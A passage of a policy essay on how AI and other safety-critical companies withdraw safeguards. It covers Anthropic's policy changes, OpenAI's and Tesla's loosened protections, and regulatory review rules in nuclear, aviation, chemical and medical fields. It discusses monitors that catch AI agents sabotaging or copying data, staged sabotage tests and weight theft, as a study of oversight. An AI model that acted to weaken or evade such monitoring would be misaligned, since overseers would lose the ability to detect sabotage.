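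Greenblatt also objected to the substance of the change. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, Greenblatt argued, so a promise to resist criminals is worth less if it excludes employee accounts with access to the weights. A model that can do a junior researcher's work could also speed up AI development for whoever stole it. And employees can judge security most easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves, but if the company no longer aims to stop them, they have less ground for complaint when they find that the theft would be easy.

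Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had been breaking its own rule, which required any model that might need ASL-3 to have the full protections or interim measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would have had less reason to lower the standard if it already met it, though innocent explanations were possible. The company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late assessment might have revealed a gap that the company then covered for a few days. Outsiders could not tell which was true. Greenblatt thought a short lapse in security for this particular model would not have mattered much.

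The number of people exempted was unclear. Karnofsky later argued that the exemption naturally extended to people with authorised access at the data-centre companies that run Anthropic's models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that this interpretation covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording. No public report has linked a theft of model weights to the amendment, but a company might not detect or announce a theft.

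### Anthropic's commitment to pause, February 2026

Under the pause commitment, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic would first use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

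Anthropic widened the exception for reckless rivals before it dropped the commitment. According to GovAI, the 2023 first version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this into the clause that later appeared in footnote 17 of version 2.2.

Anthropic employees had about a year to object to the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the public could not read it until 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who dates the first widely accessible internal discussion to January 2025 and says many employees could read something close to the final draft for at least three months. Mowshowitz also learned that the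 board approved the rewrite only "very recently" before publication.

The timing resembles that of the security amendment. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to establish. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, a new policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. The change was not simply an escape from the obligation, since the company had been drafting the policy for months and still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

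#### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic wrote that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. The company therefore had a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act, in a political climate that had turned towards competitiveness.

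The requirements for more capable models might also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

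Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, though it added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the commitment because it foresaw a conflict, before the commitment had forced it to pause.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on how a promise the company could not keep affects daily work. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. Employees who thought such a pause would be a mistake had a reason to argue that each model was still below the threshold, which made honest risk assessment harder. Security staff also had to plan for a target they could not reach instead of choosing the most useful work they could finish.

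By contrast, Karnofsky credits the old policy with Anthropic's success in making its biology filters hard to get around, a goal that was ambitious but achievable by many teams working together. Karnofsky does not rule out Anthropic pausing alone in future, but doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance. Karnofsky expected that such a pause in the climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money.

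Karnofsky also gives rare evidence about the effect of having to disclose changes later. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, employees discussing a change to the filters, or an exemption for a customer, often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged, but did not forbid, changes that increased risk. This is the impression of one insider who prefers flexible rules, but it suggests that a duty to explain can influence a decision before it is made. Such a duty probably works best when the people who want the change also expect to write the explanation.

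#### The objections

The critics object that people had relied on Anthropic's old policy. Hardly any of them wanted the company to keep a bad promise just because it had made one. Mowshowitz says so explicitly, and Habryka calls the policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. But Habryka also reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even if it later changed its mind. Mowshowitz says people decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly because of such assurances. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the company used the commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.

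Thomas disputes some of this, pointing out, for instance, that the early policy never defined a "commitment" and that its authors hoped it would lead to regulation. But Thomas concedes that the policy's first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much firmer than they were, and that this deserves criticism.

A second objection concerns incentives. A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly faces public anger. Mowshowitz complains that Karnofsky treats this anger as a reason to make fewer promises, even though nothing else enforced them. The new roadmap of public goals may still motivate staff, but Mowshowitz expects it to have less force when a goal becomes burdensome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, could recall only one partial exception to the pattern of AI companies abandoning safety promises when keeping them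 becomes burdensome.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on published risk assessments but worried that, without a clear threshold, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz also points out that the old exception let Anthropic cross a threshold after a reckless rival had done so, whereas the new policy lets it cross first.

Much of Karnofsky's case survives these objections. Whether the rule was good is a separate question from whether the company owed something to those who relied on it, and a review by company insiders alone is likely to focus on the first. Even a month of public comment would have raised the second with the board before it voted. Both Mowshowitz and Habryka do think Anthropic was right to abandon the commitment openly, and Mowshowitz considers this much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

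GovAI's two authors began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They considered three options for a company that did not expect to pause. It could keep the commitment and fall behind if it honoured it. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Finally, it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. They preferred this last option, and they also liked the new reports on internal models.

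They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted far more scrutiny than admitting to high risk in a published report. They gave this concern somewhat less weight because they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have added, including board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Requiring that approval would have created a new veto over release to make up for the lost safeguard.

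Nine months later Anthropic paused its general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, though no rule required it to. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can pause without having committed to it in advance. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but the pause is too recent to show whether it meets those conditions.

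### The Pentagon's demand, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, is the one case in which the developer wanted to keep the safeguard. The safeguard was a set of limits on how customers may use Anthropic's model, Claude. Federal contractors have worked with Claude since 2024, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, and the Pentagon signed its first direct contract with Anthropic in 2025.

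Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's wording would have replaced those limits with the limits set by law, so a later change in the law could have loosened them without Anthropic's consent.

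Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, so in effect it held a veto over the withdrawal. The Pentagon could object by buying from another company, but the government went much further. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The directives first appeared on social media. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive one formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

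Because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results:

| Date in 2026 | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks one designation temporarily | |
| 8 April | | Declines to suspend the other designation |
| 19 May | | Hears arguments |
| August | Finds the designation unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the other designation, 2 to 1 |

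In March the California judge called the government's action "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor reported, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In the later ruling for Anthropic, the judge called the record justifying the government's actions "slim". The appeals court, however, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision on the designation before it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

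According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk of the kind the statute covers. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering seeking further review.

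Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, a lawyer arguing against the designation said the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. As in an ordinary market, refusing to withdraw a safeguard would then cost the developer one contract, here worth up to $200 million. A designation that also scares off other customers makes refusal far more expensive, and a company with less money might have given in during the first week. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it acknowledged that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

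Anthropic's veto also gave limited protection because it applies only to Claude. If the Pentagon finds a supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes", the people the limits were meant to protect are no safer. Only Congress could impose limits on every supplier. Still, the refusal is evidence that a developer will sometimes keep a safeguard despite serious consequences. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of Anthropic's promises, gives the company credit for refusing, and places more hope in a stand taken now than in a promise to take one later.

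### ChatGPT's restrictions, from October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious in conversations about mental health, after reports that long exchanges with it had deepened some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax these restrictions in most cases. He wrote that they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that OpenAI had now been able to mitigate the serious issues. He also said the company would allow erotica for verified adults in December.

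Management made the decision. On the same day, OpenAI introduced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members study subjects such as psychology and child development. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council could advise against a change but not block it.

OpenAI did not publish its evidence for the plan until 27 October, 13 days after the announcement. It estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had cited that month. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers across several kinds of sensitive conversation. This supports Altman's claim to some extent, but OpenAI set the standard and did the measuring itself.

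In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the council's members had unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for erotica when they met in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks. By then OpenAI had moved the launch from December to early 2026. Later in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

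The advisers got what they wanted on erotica without having a veto, but it is hard to know how much they contributed. The age checks were not working well enough, some employees and investors were uneasy, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on its main products. Any of these might have been enough. The relaxation of the mental-health restrictions is harder to follow because Altman's post did not specify which ones would go, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare the old settings with the new.

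### Tesla's driver monitoring, from December 2023

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. As a safeguard, the car monitors whether the driver is doing so. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen this monitoring, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had investigated for more than two years. NHTSA found that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept that analysis but agreed to send the cars new software with more prominent warnings, extra checks and a suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

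In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and that a driver could readily reverse that part, so the person the safeguard was supposed to check could withdraw it. NHTSA also cited its own tests of updated cars and crashes that had happened since the update. By that May, it had identified 20 such crashes.

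Tesla then relaxed some of the monitoring in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In 2024 it stopped requiring drivers to tug the steering wheel regularly, as long as a cabin camera could see them watching the road. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the latest version would, depending on the surrounding traffic, let drivers text at the wheel, which nearly every US state bans.

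A camera that follows drivers' eyes may well be a better safeguard than the steering-wheel check, which drivers had fooled by hanging weights on the wheel, but allowing texting lowers the standard of attention. Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval for either change, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator acts if it later finds a defect. NHTSA has considerable power because it can demand data and press for another recall, but an investigation takes years, while Tesla can send new software to millions of cars overnight.

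### Anthropic's testing interval, October 2024

The last case is a withdrawal that probably did some good. Anthropic's first safety policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months. It kept a separate requirement to test a model fully after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

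Anthropic made this decision itself, and no outsider could have blocked it. It announced the change on the day the new version took effect. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. According to Anthropic's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

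This is a plausible trade. A hurried test that misses what a model can do gives false reassurance, and running it twice as often does not help much. No public evidence links the longer interval to any harm. The company relaxed a rule shortly after breaking it, which would look bad without the explanation, and a six-month gap is riskier when models improve quickly. But a reviewer who could block the change would have had good reason to approve it, perhaps on condition that the company was using the missing techniques by the next round.

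The same revision also made changes that were less clearly improvements. For example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It argued that those models were not yet dangerous enough to justify the commitment. A single vote on the whole document would have made it hard to approve one change while questioning the other.

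### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decided | Who else had a say beforehand | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security standard | CEO, Responsible Scaling Officer and board | LTBT, by consultation | By the effective date, as a "minor revision" |
| Anthropic, commitment to pause | The same | LTBT, by consultation; staff saw drafts | On the effective date |
| Pentagon's demand | Anthropic, which refused | The Pentagon, as a customer | During the dispute |
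| OpenAI, ChatGPT restrictions | Management | Advisory council, without a veto | On announcement, before the evidence |
| Tesla, driver monitoring | Tesla | Nobody; NHTSA can act afterwards | On or around release of the software |
| Anthropic, testing interval | Anthropic | No outsider with a veto | On the effective date |

In all five cases of loosening, the company needed no consent from anyone outside it. People outside management sometimes had influence, but it depended on press attention or on a regulator with the power to punish. OpenAI's advisers may have helped to stop the erotica plan, and NHTSA's investigation had led to the Tesla recall.

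Most of the changes also came when the safeguard had started to cause difficulties for the company, or was about to. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before applying it, and lengthened the testing interval after missing a deadline. OpenAI was hearing complaints from users. This timing is consistent with Greenblatt's worry about convenient timing, but also with honest learning, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they have to follow it. It is not possible to tell from these cases which explanation is right, and both may be true of the same decision.

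These six cases cannot show how common either kind of withdrawal is. Half of them come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes old versions, redlines and reasons. xAI deleted its numerical limit on dishonesty without explanation, so far less is known about that change. A company that switched off an internal monitor and told nobody would not appear here. A list of known cases therefore makes open companies look worse than secretive ones, and probably omits the withdrawals that a review would most need to catch.

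The effects are just as uncertain. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have honoured its old commitment to pause, so nobody can say how much protection was lost when it was dropped. Some of the 20 Tesla crashes would have happened even with an excellent monitor, so the count alone does not show whether the recall failed. To judge that, NHTSA would need to know how far and on what kinds of road the updated cars had driven using Autopilot, and how often similar cars crashed before the update. For most safeguards on AI models, regulators do not even have a count of comparable incidents.

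## How other safety-critical fields review the removal of a safeguard

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medical devices have tracked failures for decades, and their rules specify who may remove a safeguard and on what conditions. Most of these rules sort proposed changes by the risk they add and send only the serious ones to someone other than the proposer for review. Few ban removal outright or leave the decision to the person who wants the safeguard removed. The manager in the logging example, who wants to switch off the scanner and the logs while the AI agents keep working, would be treated quite differently from field to field.

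### Changing a nuclear plant

A US nuclear operator's licence is based partly on a final safety analysis report, which is roughly a reactor's safety case. The report describes the plant and its procedures and analyses how the plant would cope with various accidents. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may later change the plant on its own authority, unless the change conflicts with the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. If it does, the operator must first get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

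The text in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, counts a removal as a change. An operator needs approval if a change would:

- cause a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
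- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of analysis that supported the safety report.

The manager's plan would probably meet one of the first four. If an agent starts copying customer data, the scanner might detect it within minutes, but without the scanner the copying could go on for weeks. The manager would therefore need prior approval from a body that doesn't pay for the scanner. A manager who thought the extra risk was minimal would have to write down why. The company would have to keep that evaluation for as long as it held the licence and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

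The criterion about methods covers a less obvious way to weaken a safeguard. Suppose the manager leaves the scanner alone but replaces the test that measures how well it works with an easier one. An operator that made a similar change would need approval, unless the new results were "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC had already approved the new method for that use. The rule also covers experiments, so switching off the scanner for a week to see what happens would have to pass the same criteria.

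According to NRC (1999), the commissioners wanted "minimal" to mean more than negligible. For the consequences of an accident, NRC staff and the industry agreed to define it as a tenth of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline. An NRC advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified this figure.

Such increases can also add up. For the purposes of the rule, the safety report includes the changes that the operator has already made, so each new change starts from the current level of risk. Suppose an accident would expose people to a dose of 5 on a scale where the guideline is 25. The operator may add 2 without approval, then a tenth of the remaining 18, and so on. After seven such changes the dose is above 15, three times where it began, and the operator has never needed permission. (A lower guideline for the particular accident may stop the climb sooner.)

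In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rule. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an operator use a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how often chains of failures would damage the reactor core, to show that an increase in likelihood is minimal. The NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the change must preserve safety margins and backup layers of protection. Operators could also adopt new methods of analysis without separate approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking those methods. The agency argues that the current rule makes operators seek permission to use better tools. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

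### When the regulator wants to add something

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.109, restrains the regulator instead of the operator. It covers backfits, which are changes the NRC imposes on a plant after licensing it. Under eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the agency may ordinarily require a backfit only if its analysis shows a substantial increase in protection that justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant during the work. The cost test doesn't apply if the change is necessary for adequate protection or to make the plant comply with existing requirements. In an emergency, the NRC can act first and document its reasons afterwards.

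The two rules can treat the same device very differently depending on when somebody proposes it. Suppose an AI regulator with similar rules wants to require a logger for agents that already run without one. The regulator has to show that the logger would bring a substantial gain that is worth the money. If the logger was part of the system at release, the manager has to show that removing it adds no more than a minimal risk. With a logger of middling value, the regulator and the manager could both fail, and whether the company has the logger then depends on whether somebody insisted on it before release.

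The NRC argues that its backfit procedure brings discipline and predictability and makes good use of everybody's resources. Operators spend billions on a plant that meets the rules of the time, and a regulator that doesn't pay for changes could easily ask for too much. New equipment can also make a plant harder to run, so the rule lists added complexity among the factors to consider. The NRC's 1990 guide treats backfits as a normal part of regulation, provided that a formal review comes first.

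The procedure does reduce protection somewhat. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, NRC staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of certain older reactors, although the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost. The commissioners ordered sturdier vents without requiring filters, and dropped the filter proposal in 2015. They may have been right, but a cost test tends to count benefits as small when they are hard to measure, as most benefits of AI monitors are.

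The backfit rule is also partly one-way, because it covers requirements that the NRC imposes. The agency generally needs no backfit analysis to drop a requirement, though it must still follow the ordinary procedure for changing regulations. The rules for imposing new requirements may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to update how it sets new or revised requirements for existing plants.

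An AI regulator could copy the limits on operators removing safeguards without also limiting its own power to require new ones. The sunk-cost argument is much weaker for a software monitor than for a concrete building, because a company can usually add the monitor without a months-long shutdown.

### Chemical plants and the Bhopal inquiry

US plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals follow a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119. Its paragraph (l), on "management of change", requires the employer to have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, the employer must address the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. The employer must also tell workers whose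 jobs are affected about the change, and train them for it, before the process restarts. Only a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the old part, is exempt.

The procedure is the same for adding a valve and removing one. This makes sense because additions can also cause accidents. For example, an AI monitor that halts an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data fragmented.

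The employer, not OSHA, approves the changes. It writes the procedure and chooses who signs, so the manager's own boss might authorise the switch-off. But the company would need a written reason, an end date if the change was temporary, and advance notice to the security analysts, so the manager could no longer act quickly without telling anybody. In a 2009 memorandum, OSHA also applied the paragraph to organisational changes, including staffing and budget cuts that affect a covered process. A company that kept its scanner but let go of the analysts who read the alarms would need a review.

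The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, was among the accidents that led to the standard. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank containing about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The reaction heated the tank, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people. Union Carbide's investigators reported in March 1985 that the plant had shut down the tank's refrigeration in June 1984. The flare tower, which was meant to burn off escaping gas, was out of service for repairs, and the scrubber meant to neutralise it was on standby.

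Shutting down the refrigeration also disabled another safeguard, the tank's high-temperature alarm. Without cooling, the tank's contents were routinely warmer than the alarm's setting, so it could no longer warn anybody of a reaction. A reviewer who looked only at whether the plant could do without refrigeration would have missed this. The same could happen with the agents. If the manager turns off the logs to save on storage, a separate tool that searches them for stolen passwords will keep running and find nothing.

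It is unclear what a review would have achieved at Bhopal. Union Carbide later blamed sabotage by a worker, which others dispute. The scrubber and the flare tower were too small for a release of that size, so they would not have stopped it even if they had been working. Refrigeration would probably have slowed the reaction, which might have given the operators time to respond.

### Flying with a broken instrument

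Airliners have so many parts that something is often out of order, and airlines would cancel many flights if everything had to work. For each type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore publishes a master list of the equipment that may be inoperative and the conditions that apply. Each airline writes its own minimum equipment list, which can't be looser than the master list and needs FAA approval. Equipment that matters for airworthiness but isn't on the airline's list must work before the aircraft takes off.

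Most entries have a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the category. Some have their own limits and require another device to be working. For instance, FAA policy generally allows an airliner to fly with a broken cockpit voice recorder for three flight days, but only if its flight data recorder works.

An AI company could write a similar list before releasing its agents. The list might let the agents work without the scanner for three days, provided the raw logs are still recording and the agents cannot send email or change live systems. The agents would stop on the fourth day if the scanner was still off. The manager could not switch off the scanner and the logs together, because the list would allow each to be off only while the other is running. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer has up to a month to correct a rising risk, but it doesn't have to restrict the assistant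 in the meantime.

These lists cover breakdowns. An airline that wants to remove a device permanently needs separate approval to alter the aircraft, so the manager could not use the three days to begin a permanent withdrawal. The FAA lets airlines extend some of the deadlines, and an AI company would need to give that power to someone other than the manager. The lists also deal mostly with one failure at a time and leave the airline and crew to judge combinations. At Bhopal, the refrigeration, the flare tower and the scrubber might each have seemed dispensable on its own for a few weeks.

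### Changes to medical software

Makers of many moderate-risk medical devices need FDA clearance before selling them. Under 21 CFR 807.81, they need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes says the maker should seek a new clearance if a change introduces a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not effectively control, or if it creates or modifies a measure that controls a risk of serious harm. Switching off an alarm that warns of a dangerous dose would clearly meet the second condition.

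If a change only strengthens a device's cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, the manufacturer only has to document it. Fast protection is worth more here than a thorough review, as with the drug warnings that manufacturers can add immediately. For other controls on serious harm, the FDA can require clearance for adding a new control as well as for removing an old one.

Under the guidance, the maker accounts for accumulated small changes by comparing each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, rather than the previous one. If the manager raises the scanner's alarm threshold in small steps from 50 to 55, then to 60 and eventually to 90, the maker compares each new threshold with 50. The maker still makes the judgment itself and keeps its reasoning on file, and the FDA may disagree when it inspects the company.

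Manufacturers of AI devices often retrain their models, so a full review of every update would be too slow. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan for an AI device should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

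The board that approves the release of the agents could do the same for the scanner. Its plan might let the platform team set the alarm threshold anywhere from 50 to 70, provided the scanner still catches at least 95% of 500 staged sabotage attempts. The team would need the board's approval to set a higher threshold or switch the scanner off. The board would then not have to review most routine adjustments.

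A setting that really catches only 94% of attempts would still pass a test of this size about one time in five. If the team tests five such settings, each on fresh staged attempts, and keeps whichever passes, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit how many times the team can run the test, or at least require it to report the failures.

### Withdrawing a public rule

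American courts have asked the same question about safety regulations. In 1977 the US government required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, beginning with 1982 models, and estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, rescinded the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers planned to meet it mostly with belts that people could detach and leave detached, so NHTSA was no longer sure that the rule would do much good. (The person in the seat could have withdrawn the safeguard, much as Tesla drivers could reverse part of their recall.)

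In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the rescission to the same standard as the adoption of a rule. It rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should review a rescission as leniently as an agency's decision not to regulate at all. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to explain why it didn't simply require airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly, since people who don't buckle their belts may not take the trouble to detach one. The Court sent the matter back to the agency, and in 1984 the government issued a new version of the requirement.

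*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) clarified how much an agency has to explain when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on swearing in broadcasts, and the Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain in more detail if the change contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

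If these cases applied to the manager, the manager would have to explain why the company shouldn't fix the scanner if false alarms are the problem, or keep the logs and drop only the scanner. If the company told the board last year that the scanner lowered the risk, the manager would also have to explain what it has learned since. The manager could still win with decent answers. Critics of Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment also appealed to reliance on the old policy, but no court could send the company's explanation back as inadequate, because these doctrines bind government agencies, not companies. They don't bind the president directly either, so nobody could use them to challenge the revocation of President Biden's order on AI.

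Congress has gone further for water pollution. Under section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, added in 1987, a factory's renewed discharge permit generally cannot have weaker limits than the old one. The exceptions are more useful as a model than the ban, because they list what counts as a good reason:

- The factory has changed materially and substantially.
- New information has come to light that would have justified weaker limits originally, but revised test methods don't count.
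- The permit writer made a technical mistake or misread the law.
- Events outside the factory's control make weaker limits necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists.
- The factory installed the required treatment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limits. The new limits may then reflect what it achieved.

Even with an exception, the permit cannot go below the national minimum in force or allow a breach of water-quality standards. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not loosen a standard just because it was expensive to meet. It could get relief if it had built the required security and still fallen short, but not if it merely expected to fall short. Anthropic would therefore have had to try to meet its later security standards before dropping its commitment to pause. A rival's recklessness is arguably an event outside a developer's control, and people would argue at length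 over whether a reasonable remedy existed.

### Five ways to review a withdrawal

These rules combine a few basic devices, which a company or a legislature could adopt separately.

| Device | Where regulators use it | What happens to the manager's plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by size of risk | Nuclear plants, medical software | The manager may make trivial changes alone, but needs approval for this one | Small changes can add up, and somebody has to estimate the risk |
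| Time limit | Minimum equipment lists | The scanner may be off for three days, and then the agents stop | Extensions can turn a temporary gap into a permanent one |
| Substitute of equal strength | Replacements in kind, nuclear codes and standards | The manager may replace the scanner with one at least as good | Somebody has to define "as good" |
| Advance approval | Change plans for AI devices | The manager may adjust the threshold within a range, but not switch the scanner off | The plan can't foresee every useful change |
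| Reasoned explanation | Government rules | The manager must answer the obvious objections and consider alternatives | A skilled writer can defend a poor decision |

Under the nuclear version of the equal-strength test, operators have been able since 1971 to ask the NRC to accept an alternative to certain engineering codes if it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety. An operator can also argue that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating gain. The NRC has to authorise the alternative, so the operator does not judge its own substitute. Anthropic's promise to keep certain protections "equally or more robust" uses the same kind of test but does not specify who judges whether it has been met.

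Screening has to come before the other devices, because without it a company must either review everything or let its staff decide informally what to review. The two screening rules differ mainly in their baseline, which is the last approved version for the FDA and the current version for the NRC. The FDA's baseline seems safer for AI, because developers change their systems far more often than operators modify reactors.

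None of these devices works well in a company that treats them as a formality, where a manager can fill in a form about the scanner without thinking it through. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath compliant-looking procedures in Japan's nuclear sector before Fukushima.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

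Experts disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of older industries. Kierans and colleagues write that some people would transfer existing controls with minor adjustments, while others would choose a separate tool for each kind of harm, which is the approach they favor. Other researchers have found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medicine reveal problems in machine learning, but work in practice only alongside continuous monitoring after release. If so, withdrawing a monitor is worse than withdrawing most other safeguards, because the other reviews depend on what it records.

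AI services change faster than nuclear plants or aircraft. A nuclear operator may report its own changes every 24 months, and in that time an AI developer may release several generations of models. The agents that made the scanner seem unnecessary in January may have been replaced by June. A change to an AI service can also reach every user within minutes, whereas an airline that defers a repair usually exposes only the passengers of one aircraft. AI developers would need to report every few weeks and have a way to loosen a safeguard for a small share of users first.

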